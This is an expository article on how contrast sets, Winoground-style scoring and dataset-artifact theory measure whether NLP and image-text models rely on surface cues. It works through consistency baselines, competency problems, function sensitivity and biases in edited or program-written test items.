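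The baseline is also useful for comparing versions of one model. Johnson and Marasović tested two sizes of a question-answering model, UnifiedQA-v2, on CondaQA, a reading dataset about negation, using pairs in which the second passage no longer contains the negation. The smaller version had 67.1% accuracy and 42.4% consistency, compared with the consistency of about 45% that independent errors would give. The version with 3 billion parameters had 76.8% accuracy and 60.7% consistency, compared with a baseline of about 59%. Consistency therefore rose a few points more than the gain in accuracy alone would predict.

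### Matching images and captions

Tests of models that handle both images and text often use a stricter all-or-nothing rule. The best known is Winoground (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which has 400 groups of two photographs and two captions. The two captions in a group use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and chose the photographs from scratch, whereas a contrast set is built around a pivot from an older test.

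The model assigns a number $s(C, I)$ to each combination of caption and image, which says how well they fit. Thrush and colleagues compute three scores from the four numbers:

- The text score counts a group if, for each image, the right caption gets the higher number.
- The image score counts a group if, for each caption, the right image gets the higher number.
- The group score counts a group only if it passes both tests.

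A model that assigned scores at random would pass the text test in 25% of groups, because it has to get two 50-50 comparisons right, and the same holds for the image test. To pass the group test, it has to score both correct combinations above both incorrect ones. Only one of the six equally likely pairs of top scores meets this condition, so it would pass in 16.7% of groups.

In 2022, none of the models reached even chance. The best, VinVL, had a group score of 14.5, and the widely used model CLIP had 8.0. Crowd workers scored 85.5. The models scored below chance for the same reason that the parser's consistency was low. A model that picks the same photograph for both captions always fails the group test, while one that guesses at random sometimes passes. Thrush and colleagues suspected that models were doing this when both photographs came from the same series, because most models scored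 zero on those groups.

A low group score also has causes other than difficulty with word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of Winoground examples need complex reasoning about the image and text, and 12.5% contain unusual or nearly ungrammatical wording.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score understates what models can do. Suppose a model gives the first image 0.9 with its own caption and 0.8 with the other, and gives the second image 0.4 with its own caption and 0.3 with the other. It picks the right caption for each image, but it rates the first image higher for both captions, so it fails the image test and therefore the group test. Zhu and colleagues propose comparing only the total scores of the two possible pairings. Here the correct pairing gets 1.3 and the wrong one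 1.1, so the model passes.

Under this matching rule, the Winoground score of SigLIP-B16, a small image-text model, rose from 10.25 to 67, and that of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, rose from 69.75 to 91.38. Zhu and colleagues also turn such a result into an ordinary group score by training the model further on the pairings it selected. The model then passes the original test wherever those pairings were correct. Repeating this training, starting with the model's most confident pairings and without using the correct answers, raised SigLIP-B16's score to 72.5.

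Much of the jump comes from the change in scoring rule. With only two possible pairings, the chance of guessing correctly rises from one in six to one in two, so SigLIP-B16's score of 67 is about a third of the way from chance to perfect. This is still solid evidence that the model detects some of the difference between the captions, which its group score of 10.25 did not show. GPT-4.1 changes less, from 64% of the way between chance and perfect under the old rule to 83% under the new one.

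Unlike the old rule, the new one also gives the model the information that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. The equivalent on a contrast set would be to tell the parser that the two sentences have different attachments and ask only which is which. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version without the groups, in which SigLIP-B16 had to match all the images to all the captions at once, and it got 44.4% right on Winoground. A model that found the right group from the words alone and guessed between its two images would get 50%, so this result is no evidence that SigLIP-B16 understands word order.

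Their claim that GPT-4.1 is the first model to surpass people on Winoground also warrants caution. The human score of 85.5 comes from crowd workers who saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they could see both images and both captions together. The matching rule gives a model roughly that advantage. On the original group score, GPT-4.1 was almost 16 points behind the crowd workers.

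The appropriate score depends on the use. When a model judges whether a single caption fits a single photograph, there is no second pair to compare, so a fixed preference for certain images will cause errors. The matching rule is better for the narrower question of whether the model represents word order at all.

### Scores since 2020

On Winoground, the best group score without the matching rule rose from 14.5 in 2022 to 69.75 for GPT-4.1. For the ten original contrast sets, scores for models from 2025 or 2026 are scarce. The fullest later account is *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023). They trained 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters on standard tasks and gave them several kinds of robustness test, including two of the contrast sets. The accuracies below are for the best model on each test, among those that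 scored at least 85% on the ordinary test.

| Edited items | 2020 score | Best score in 2023 | Gap to the ordinary test in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 84.2 | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| BoolQ | 71.1 | 79.3 | 9.9 |

The film-review contrast set had become nearly as easy for models as ordinary film reviews. On BoolQ, the best model still got about one in five edited questions wrong. The 2023 figures look somewhat better partly because they use the best of many models for each test, while Gardner and colleagues reported only one model per dataset. The gap was also smaller for film reviews in the crowd-written revisions by Kaushik and colleagues, at 2.1 points compared with 9.2 for natural language inference.

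The IMDb results also show that the measured drop depends on which original reviews are used as the baseline. The best score on the unedited reviews in the contrast set was 99.6%, more than four points above the same model's score on the ordinary test set. These reviews were therefore easier than average, so a comparison with the ordinary test set understates how much the edits lowered the score.

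Measuring consistency on the full range of datasets with all 19 models would have taken 570 training runs, so Gupta and colleagues prompted a single model, Flan-T5-11B, with an instruction and eight worked examples. The model had already been trained on the training data of every dataset they tested it on except CondaQA, which they had added to the contrast sets from 2020. They left out the image dataset NLVR2 and also parsing, where prompting did not give reasonable results.

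Flan-T5's consistency rose sharply on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but was high only on IMDb. On DROP and BoolQ, it did better than its 2020 predecessor on the ordinary test without a matching gain in consistency. Its accuracy on the original items in each contrast set was also much higher than its consistency. Some of that gap arises because a set counts as correct only if the model gets every item in it right, but Gupta and colleagues did not measure how much. This effect is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress on DROP and BoolQ, because the sets had not grown since 2020.

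Asking Flan-T5 to reason step by step did not improve its consistency on any dataset. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the majority answer helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES. Tülu 2 and Llama 2, two newer models with 13 billion parameters, were on average less consistent than Flan-T5. None of these models had the extensive reasoning training that leading models have since received, so these results are weak evidence of how reasoning affects consistency in current models.

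In the same study, Gupta and colleagues also tested models on data from sources they weren't trained on. For 14 common combinations of training and test data, at least one model scored above 90% on its own test set and lost no more than three points on the other. Gupta and colleagues consider such combinations to be largely of no further use as tests of robustness. Small, targeted checks were harder. Models trained to spot duplicate questions all scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but each scored 95% or lower on more than half of 53 simple checks of skills such as handling negation.

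Automatic attacks, by contrast, looked more damaging than they were. These programs change words or letters until a model makes a mistake, assuming that the correct answer stays the same. One of them, TextFooler, appeared to succeed against a version of GPT-2 on 94.9% of NLI items. The rate fell to 6% once Gupta and colleagues excluded edits that had changed the correct answer and edits that a simple detector caught. They had trained the detector on TextFooler's output, which made the edits easier to catch, and they used GPT-4 to judge the labels, with an estimated error of 10% to 20%. Even so, for three of the five attack programs, about 40% of the altered NLI items no longer had their original label.

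## Why do small edits defeat models that pass the ordinary test?

The usual explanation is that models rely on surface cues, which the edits leave in place while changing the correct answer. In the parsing edit that replaced "local US commanders" with "great urgency", for example, the words "demanded talks with" stayed the same. A parser that has learned to attach "with" to "talks" whenever it sees these words will treat both sentences alike and get one wrong. Gardner and colleagues think their parser did this. They doubt that an ordinary test would ever have revealed it, because any particular three-word sequence is rare.

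As *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out, a predictor that relies solely on an accidental correlation can't label both the original and the edited item correctly. Most models presumably rely on cues only some of the time. Suppose a task has two labels, and every edit reverses the label but keeps the cue. A model follows the cue on a share $q$ of items and uses some sounder method, with accuracy $k$, on the rest. If the cue points to the right answer for a share $a$ of the original items, it does so for only $1-a$ of the edited ones. The drop in accuracy is then

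$$[qa+(1-q)k]-[q(1-a)+(1-q)k]=q(2a-1).$$

If a cue is right 80% of the time and the model follows it on a quarter of the items, the drop is 15 points, about the median for the ten original contrast sets. Modest reliance on cues could therefore produce drops of the observed size, though the arithmetic can't show that it did.

### Competency problems

A later paper with the same first author sets out which cues should count as illegitimate. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, describe each input as a list of yes/no features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, such as whether a given word is present, with a label $y$ that is 0 or 1. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label:

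$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\tfrac12 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

"The film was good" and "the film was not bad" are favourable, while "the film was bad" and "the film was not good" are unfavourable. "Good", "bad" and "not" each appear once with each label, so a reader has to combine the words to determine the label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that any test of language understanding has to remove correlations between single features and the correct label. They accept that "amazing" usually goes with praise in real reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews could sensibly use it. But anyone who knows English knows that the word can also appear in a hostile review, through negation or sarcasm for instance, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues also admit that what counts as a single feature is somewhat arbitrary. In most of their analysis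 it is a word.

### How biased collection creates artifacts

People who write or select examples have habits that disturb this balance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues model the result of those habits as a process of rejection. A writer draws an item from a balanced source. If it has feature $x_i$ and label 0, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. For example, the writer might discard some of the negative reviews that contain "amazing".

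Half of the drawn items with the feature have label 1, and the writer keeps them all. The other half have label 0, and the writer keeps a share $1-r$ of them. In the finished dataset,

$$p(y=1\mid x_i=1)=\frac{\frac12}{\frac12+\frac12(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This equals 0.5 when the writer rejects nothing and rises to 1 when the writer rejects every mismatched item.

To detect the bias, one counts the $n$ occurrences of the feature and finds the share $\hat p$ that have label 1. With $p=1/(2-r)$, the variance of that share is

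$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}.$$

The paper prints the square of $(1-r)/(2-r)^2$ here, which appears to be a slip. With no bias, the printed formula would give $1/(16n)$, while the paper's own significance test uses the correct value, $1/(4n)$. That test computes

$$z=\frac{\hat p-\frac12}{\sqrt{1/(4n)}},$$

which measures how many standard errors the observed share lies above one half. Its expected value under the rejection model is $\sqrt n\cdot r/(2-r)$.

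Suppose a writer rejects one mismatched item in five, so that $r=0.2$. The label's probability given the feature is then $1/1.8$, or 0.556.

| Occurrences of the feature | Expected share with label 1 | Standard error of the share | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.556 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 0.556 | 0.022 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.556 | 0.011 | 5.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.556 | 0.006 | 9.9 |

Collecting more data in the same way gives a more precise estimate, but of 0.556 rather than 0.5. The bias stays the same size and becomes easier to detect, for a statistician and for a model in training.

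A word that predicts a label correctly 55.6% of the time is of little use alone, but several such words can be useful together. Each one multiplies the odds of its label by 1.25. If five of them point to the same label and occur independently of each other given the label, the odds are about 3 to 1, and a model that combined them would be right about 75% of the time from those words alone.

Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because opposite biases partly cancel. It doesn't help with habits they share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

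### What the test finds in SNLI and in parsing

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues applied the test to every word in SNLI, comparing each label's share with one third because SNLI has three labels. Some of the 28,000 words would look skewed by chance, so they divided their 1% significance level by 28,000. This puts the threshold at a z-score of about 5. In a two-label task, a word with the mild bias in the table would reach that threshold after roughly 2,000 occurrences.

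They found many more artifacts than earlier searches, which had ranked words by how strongly they predicted a label. Those searches find words like "nobody" but miss common words that are only slightly skewed toward one label. "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for the neutral label, perhaps because many neutral sentences contain clauses of purpose. "There" ranked first for entailment and "near" fifth. Far fewer words crossed the threshold in a random 24% of the training data, as the formula predicts, because a word with the same skew but a quarter of the occurrences has half the z-score.

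A skewed word does no harm if models ignore it, so Gardner, Merrill and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave single-word inputs to a small language model trained on SNLI, leaving one of the two sentences empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For another model, trained on the entailment dataset RTE, the gap was only 2.2 points. RTE has about a hundredth as much data as SNLI, which may explain the smaller gap, but the two models also differed.

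These results show that the model had learned the skew, including for unremarkable words. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because a one-word input gives the model no other information and it might ignore the same word in a full sentence, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues acknowledge.

The parsing analysis treated each pair of a verb and a preposition as a feature and the attachment, to noun or verb, as the label. Some pairs occur with both attachments. In "going to be a great year for Fujairah", the phrase with "for" describes the year, while in "Went to the Willow Lounge this past weekend for dinner", it describes the going. For many of the pairs that also appear in the parsing contrast set, the skew toward one attachment in the training data was close to or above the threshold for significance. This fits the parser's tendency to keep the same attachment after an edit. But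 the counts came from only one of the parser's four training collections, and the analysis did not match skewed pairs to the parser's individual errors. If cues caused the failures, errors should be most common on the most skewed pairs and should favor the attachment that was more common in training.

### When a single feature is a fair clue

One of the most skewed pairs was "have" with "of". In a phrase like "have a cup of tea", "of" attaches to the noun, and it attaches to "have" only in archaic or odd constructions. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues say in a footnote that this pair is not an artifact, since English grammar almost entirely determines the answer, but their statistical test can't be used to distinguish it from a habit of the writers.

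Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to the theory on broader grounds. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Under the competency definition, the two correlations have the same status. But it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

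Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show where such correlations come from. Its sentences have a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective phrase. Suppose speakers express 90% of positive opinions plainly ("is delicious") and 10% through negation ("isn't disappointing"), and do the same for negative opinions ("is disappointing", "isn't delicious"). If the two kinds of opinion are equally common, a sentence with "delicious" is positive 90% of the time. The word predicts the label because people usually speak plainly, not because any writer has rejected anything. For every feature to be uninformative, speakers would have to say "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious", and no subject could attract more praise than another. With a larger grammar, even more such coincidences would have to occur.

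A feature can also affect the answer without predicting it in the data. If speakers used all four forms equally often, neither the verb phrase nor the adjective alone would predict the label, but changing either one would still reverse it.

This objection means the theory can't serve as a definition of a spurious correlation. Eisenstein concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation alone is not sufficient. The z-test can identify suspect features, but someone who knows the task has to decide which of them should affect the answer.

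The theory works better as a standard for designing tests, which was already part of its purpose. When an edit reverses a two-way label, every word it leaves in place occurs once with each label in the resulting pair. Across many such pairs, neither those words nor their combinations predict the label, however skewed the original dataset was. Combinations matter because a dataset can be balanced for every single word while a phrase such as "very good" still predicts the label, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) shows. The words that the editor changed, however, can become cues themselves.

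A model is also right to use some of the features that the z-test flags. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes the flagged features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an item with a different label would change that label to the one in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A reader needs it to tell that "The differential will not grow" contradicts a text about a differential that adds up over time, but plenty of sentences with "not" don't contradict anything. A model goes wrong with words like this when it relies on them without the rest of the sentence.

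### Why training favours rules that respond too little

Artifacts make a shortcut available, but a model could fit the same data with the correct rule. Research on the sensitivity of functions helps to explain why training often ends with the shortcut. For a function $f$ on strings of $N$ bits, the sensitivity at an input $x$ is the number of single-bit changes that alter the output:

$$s(f,x)=\left|\{i: f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\}\right|,$$

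where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is even, has the maximum sensitivity of $N$ everywhere, because every flip changes the answer. A function that simply returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1. Majority, which asks whether there are more ones than zeros, has a sensitivity of zero except where the two are nearly equal in number.

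An ordinary dataset provides little information about sensitivity because it rarely contains close neighbours. In 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, the chance that at least one pair differs in exactly one position is about 1 in 55,000. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues infer that a function with low sensitivity can fit such a sample perfectly even if the true function is highly sensitive. A learner biased towards simple functions will then tend to choose one whose output changes too rarely. A contrast set supplies the missing neighbours, and its label changes give a lower bound on the true function's sensitivity around each pivot.

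Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained networks on randomly labelled samples of this size. They compared transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text in sequence. Both started with insensitive functions and moved to more sensitive ones during training. Once both fitted every training label, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'. Sensitivity also rose during training on two sets of film reviews, but the finding that transformers end up less sensitive applies only to the bit strings.

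Part of the reason seems to be that transformers favor functions with low sensitivity, meaning that small changes to the input rarely change the output. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its weights usually destroy much of that sensitivity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) considers functions with very few inputs of zero sensitivity, such as parity. It proves that the weights for these functions fill a region of zero volume, so randomly chosen starting weights almost surely miss it. In the paper's experiments, the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training. The theorems concern idealized networks and inputs that grow without limit, so they explain a tendency more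 than they predict any particular failure. Transformers have also learned moderately sensitive functions in practice, including QR code decoding in *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025).

The closest parallel to passing an ordinary test comes from *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), in which Peters, Deng and colleagues trained transformers on bit strings with some bits randomly flipped, but computed the labels from the clean strings. On many randomly chosen functions, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on held-out data with the same noise but did not recover the rule that had produced the labels. They had often learned a less sensitive function that did about as well on the noisy data. Testing on clean inputs exposed this mistake, which held-out data from the same source could not do.

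Text has no exact equivalent of flipping one bit. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) replace part of a sentence with alternatives that a language model finds plausible and measure how much the label varies. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", every likely substitute for "seductive" is also favourable, so the variance is zero. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the substitutes for "funny" range from "bleak" to "honest", and the variance is about 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. Block sensitivity is the largest sum of these variances across all ways of dividing the text into separate parts. It is high when many different small edits could each change the answer.

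Hahn and colleagues prove that a classifier that averages features of a few neighbouring words has limited block sensitivity, however long the text is. LSTMs have no such limit, but the ones the team trained on highly sensitive functions did little better than chance even after 100,000 steps. Across 15 language tasks, sensitivity was higher for the difficult GLUE tasks than for simple text classification, and it predicted how well simple models did. Whole film reviews probably have low sensitivity because reviewers repeat their opinions in many places, which may be one reason models did fairly well on the edited reviews.

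These experiments used small networks without pretraining, while most of the models that failed on contrast sets were pretrained. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it turns text into a form that lets an insensitive function compute the answer. Nobody has measured how much of the drop on contrast sets comes from a preference for insensitive functions. That preference should lead models to repeat their answer after an edit. Among the five datasets with one edit per pivot, only parsing clearly shows this pattern, though shared difficulty may hide it in the others.

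### Could the edited items simply be worse?

Even a model that used no cues would lose points if the edits had made the items harder, the wording awkward or the gold labels wrong. To help check for these problems, the same editors could make a second edit to each original item, of the same kind and size, that keeps both the cue and the answer. A model that follows the cue would still get these items right, but harder content, awkward wording or wrong labels should lower its score on them too.

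The closest test in the original contrast sets is an edit to MATRES that changes the order in which a sentence mentions two events but not the order in which they happened. The model scored 6.5 points higher on these edits than on those that changed a word such as "once" to "before", but the comparison is inconclusive. The order of mention is itself a likely cue, and these edits change it. Some items also had several kinds of edit, and with roughly 200 items of the first type and 100 of the second, the gap could easily be due to chance.

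The model did best on the DROP edits that added a reasoning step, even though an extra step could make a question harder for any reader. Assuming the model would have scored the dataset's average of 79.9 on the original questions for all three kinds of edit, the added steps account for only about a fifth of the total loss in the sample. The largest loss came on edits that reordered events, where the order of the passage, a known cue, is misleading. A firmer test of whether harder content explains the loss would compare each edit with an unrelated question that needs the same number of steps.

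Joshi and colleagues held one cue, word overlap, fixed while varying the rest of the content. Models trained on MNLI tend to answer "entailment" when the second sentence repeats words from the first. The HANS test checks for this tendency using pairs in which all the words overlap, but only half of the pairs are entailments. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the words overlap.

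| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

If overlap alone decided the models' answers, they would fail on both sets of non-entailed pairs. RoBERTa failed on 44% of the HANS pairs but only 6% of the MNLI pairs. The HANS pairs depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as sentences that begin with "Probably". Joshi and colleagues warn that such unfamiliar features may cause much of a drop that others attribute to the cue. The MNLI pairs may also be too easy, since they can contain other artifacts, such as negation, that point to the right label.

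Nevertheless, almost all the HANS errors are in one direction, and RoBERTa gets 99.9% of the entailed pairs right. Difficulty alone would not make the errors this lopsided. The simplest reading is that the models fall back on overlap when they can't handle a construction, so unfamiliar content and cue use cause the failure together. The size of an accuracy drop on a contrast set therefore does not measure how much a model relies on a cue in ordinary text.

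Models may fail on some edited texts because the wording is unnatural. One of the published examples from ROPES contains the sentence "They exchange the sugar to each other", and another describes frogs as hard to see "when on stormy days in the plants". People's scores on ROPES fell far less than the model's, so the edited text was still clear enough for readers, but the model may cope less well with odd phrasing. With blind ratings of how natural each text sounds, one could check whether the drop persists among edits that people rate as highly as the originals. Gardner and colleagues report no such ratings. Clumsy wording is an unlikely explanation where an edit replaces one common word with another, as with "once" and "before".

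Wrong labels can't explain the drop in model accuracy on the edited film reviews. In a two-label task, a model with true accuracy $A$ scores $w(2A-1)$ lower if a share $w$ of the gold labels is wrong. About 11% of the edited reviews would need a wrong label to account for the whole drop. People's scores would then have fallen by about 10 points, but they fell by 0.4 points.

For label errors alone to explain the models' drop in accuracy on BoolQ, about one label in five would have to be wrong. A second person verified those labels, but there are no human scores to compare with the models' scores. At least one published example is doubtful. The edited question asks whether a film is "the first of multiple movies", and its gold label is yes, although the passage mentions the ninth and tenth films of the series as still to come. People who had not seen the official labels could answer all the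 edited questions, and researchers could score the models only on the items where those people agreed.

In parsing, if an edit failed to change the correct attachment, a parser that rightly kept its answer would be marked wrong and would seem to be relying on a cue. One person wrote and labelled all 150 edits, so some mistakes are likely. But the parser got exactly one sentence right in 76% of the pairs, and a perfect parser would get that result only if about three quarters of the edits had failed.

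## What can a contrast set get wrong?

A contrast set can show that a model is wrong but not that it is right, a limit Gardner and colleagues call "solely negative predictive power". If a model misses a correctly labelled edit, its decision boundary is wrong somewhere near the pivot, but a model that gets every edit right may still misclassify a neighbour that nobody wrote. Ordinary test sets, adversarial test sets and label-preserving perturbations have the same limit.

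For NLVR2, editors changed the quantifiers, numbers, objects and colours in sentences about pairs of photographs. A model that finds every object, counts them and checks their colours, but ignores word order, would get all of those edits right. It would then fail on a kind of edit the editors didn't make, such as turning "The dog is chasing the cat" into "The cat is chasing the dog".

Passing a few edits is also weak evidence about any one pivot. Suppose a pivot has five edits, about the average in BoolQ. Even if editors drew neighbours at random, a model that got only 55% of the pivot's neighbours right would pass all five about 5% of the time. Results from many pivots are stronger evidence, but only about the kinds of edit the editors chose to make.

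Gardner and colleagues go slightly beyond this limit in discussing the film reviews and PERSPECTRUM. Consistency was close to 80% on both, which they take as a sign that models already capture the targeted phenomena fairly well. The film-review edits give some reason to doubt this. In one, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end becomes one who was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". A model could label both versions correctly by reacting to "sick" and "happy", without working out how the rest of the review fits together.

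### Edits that bring their own cues

Editors have habits, just as the original writers do, so edited data can contain artifacts too. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues worked out when editing removes the skew of a single feature, such as a word, towards one label. They start from their rejection model of biased writing, with $r_i$ as the rejection probability for feature $i$. They then describe the editing with two probabilities, both for edited items that contain the feature:

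- $s_i$, the edit sensitivity, is the probability that the edit changed the label.
- $e_i$ is the probability that the edit added the feature.

They assume that features occur independently of each other, and that the choice of which features to edit is independent of whether the label changes. The probability of label 1 in an edited item with the feature is then

$$p_e(y'=1\mid x_i'=1)=\frac{1-r_i\left(s_i-e_is_i+\frac{e_i}{2}\right)}{2-r_i}.$$

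Subtracting one half and rearranging makes the result easier to read:

$$p_e-\tfrac12=\left(\frac{1}{2-r_i}-\tfrac12\right)(1-e_i)(1-2s_i).$$

The first bracket is the skew in the original data, and the other two determine how much of it survives. The product is zero only if the source had no skew ($r_i=0$), the feature is always a new addition ($e_i=1$), or the label changes exactly half the time ($s_i=\frac12$). This is Proposition 1 of the competency paper. Editors can't choose an unbiased source after the fact, and making every feature a new addition would mean inserting every word into every text that lacks it. The practical option is to change the label about half the time.

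Suppose 55.6% of the original reviews that contain a certain word are positive, and editors never add that word. If edits change the label a quarter of the time, 52.8% of the edited reviews that still contain the word are positive. If they change it half the time, the share is 50%. If they always change it, the share is 44.4%, so the skew is as large as before but toward negative reviews.

The proposition covers only the edited items. Label-changing edits still balance the words they leave in place, as described earlier, when each edited review is pooled with its pivot, because 55.6% and 44.4% average to one half. Changing the label half the time is therefore the better target for accuracy on edited items alone, while changing it every time works better for the unedited words when the pivots also count, as they do in contrast consistency.

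Neither target prevents artifacts in the words that editors add, because the independence assumption fails for those words. For example, an editor might start with perfectly balanced reviews, make favourable ones unfavourable by inserting "not", and make unfavourable ones favourable by changing an adjective. In the edited reviews, "not" would then be associated with the unfavourable label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues concede that no human editing of language will satisfy their assumptions. They treat the result as guidance that editors should aim to change the label about half the time, avoid tying label changes to particular words, and monitor the data for new artifacts.

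They compared two of the 2020 contrast sets on this basis. In BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity of the words in the questions was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were significantly associated with one answer, but almost none were in the edited questions. The formula predicts a large reduction, with about a seventh of the skew remaining for a word that has the median sensitivity and that editors never add.

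The BoolQ result is less certain for two reasons. First, there are only 339 edited questions, so most words appear too rarely for a modest skew to be detectable. If a word appears in 30 questions, about 65% of them would need to share an answer for the skew to pass even a lenient significance test. Second, the original skew was mostly towards "yes". If "yes" was the more common answer overall, edits that balanced the answers would have removed the skew from many words at once, whatever role those words played.

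In the film reviews, the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word because the editors reversed the label of every review. The overall pattern of skewed words looked the same before and after editing. The formula predicts that the skew will reverse for words the editors left alone, so they probably kept adding opinion words that suited the new label. Some of that skew is legitimate, since "happy" does help make a review favourable. But a model can therefore do well on the edited reviews by recognizing such words.

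### When every edit changes the answer

A test in which every edit reverses a two-way label has another weakness, because a model could learn that rule. If it receives a review and its edited version together, or recognizes the edited text as a variant of a review it has memorized, it can label the original and give the opposite answer for the edit, regardless of what changed. A model with 93.8% accuracy on the originals would then also score 93.8% on both the edits and consistency, compared with the 77.8% consistency that Gardner and colleagues reported. Their model could not have done this, since it received one review at a time and had not trained on edits. The risk is greater for models that have trained on similar edits.

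There is evidence that models do learn something like this rule. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, studied versions of the image-text model CLIP that other researchers had trained to reject slightly altered, wrong captions. They suspected that this training teaches a model that any change to a caption makes it wrong. To check, they added rewordings that keep the meaning. For one photograph of brown grass, the models gave these matching scores:

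| Caption | CLIP | Trained on wrong captions | Trained on wrong captions and rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (correct) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (wrong) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (correct) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Training on wrong captions made the model rank "brown" above "blue", as intended, but it also made the model rank "chestnut" last. This would have looked like an improvement on a test with only the "brown" and "blue" captions.

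Kamath and colleagues then tested models on 56,191 images, each with an original caption, a wrong one and a correct rewording. A model passed if it ranked both correct captions above the wrong one. People scored 99%. Adding the rewordings lowered CLIP's result by 12.9%, and the results of the specially trained versions by up to 38.7%. We can learn little from CLIP's drop, because the new rule is stricter. Random ranking passes 50% of the time with two captions and 33% with three. But the largest drop is more than random ranking would produce, whether measured in points or as a proportion.

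The obvious remedy is to include edits that keep the answer the same, as the contrast sets for DROP and MATRES already do, because a model that always switches its answer would get those wrong. These edits need to be varied, though. When Kamath and colleagues added rewordings to the training data, training on swapped phrases made models less oversensitive to swaps but not to replaced words, and training on replaced words reduced oversensitivity only to replaced words.

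### Wrong captions that a model can spot without the image

Many image-text tests ask a model to choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one. In several of them, people wrote the correct captions and a program produced the wrong ones by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. A reader can reject some of the results, such as "The grass is eating the horse" and "Olives and grape inside a plate", without seeing the image.

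Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *SUGARCREPE*. They took two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar, and had each pick the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks, at least one of them beat all 17 versions of CLIP. On a task about which object has which attribute, for example, the plausibility model scored 82.6% and the best CLIP model 63.4%. SNLI had the same fault, because the second sentence alone often revealed the label.

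To build a better test, also called SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible.
2. People compared each one with the photograph and removed any that were still true. If a caption mentions "a man and a child", for instance, changing "child" to "girl" may leave it correct.
3. A program balanced what remained. For each item, it calculated how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the correct caption was than the wrong one. It then kept equal numbers of items with opposite differences, so that neither score could help to identify the correct caption.

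They also left out captions altered with "no" or "not", since those words would reveal which caption was wrong. Both text-only models scored about 50%, which is chance, on the remaining 7,512 items.

Training CLIP to reject captions with a replaced word, a popular method, raised its score on program-written captions of that kind from 77.1% to 94.5%, close to the human score of 95.3%. On the replacements in SugarCrepe, the new test, the same training raised the score only from 84.8% to 88.3%, well below the human score of 98.7%. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from learning to recognize captions written by a program.

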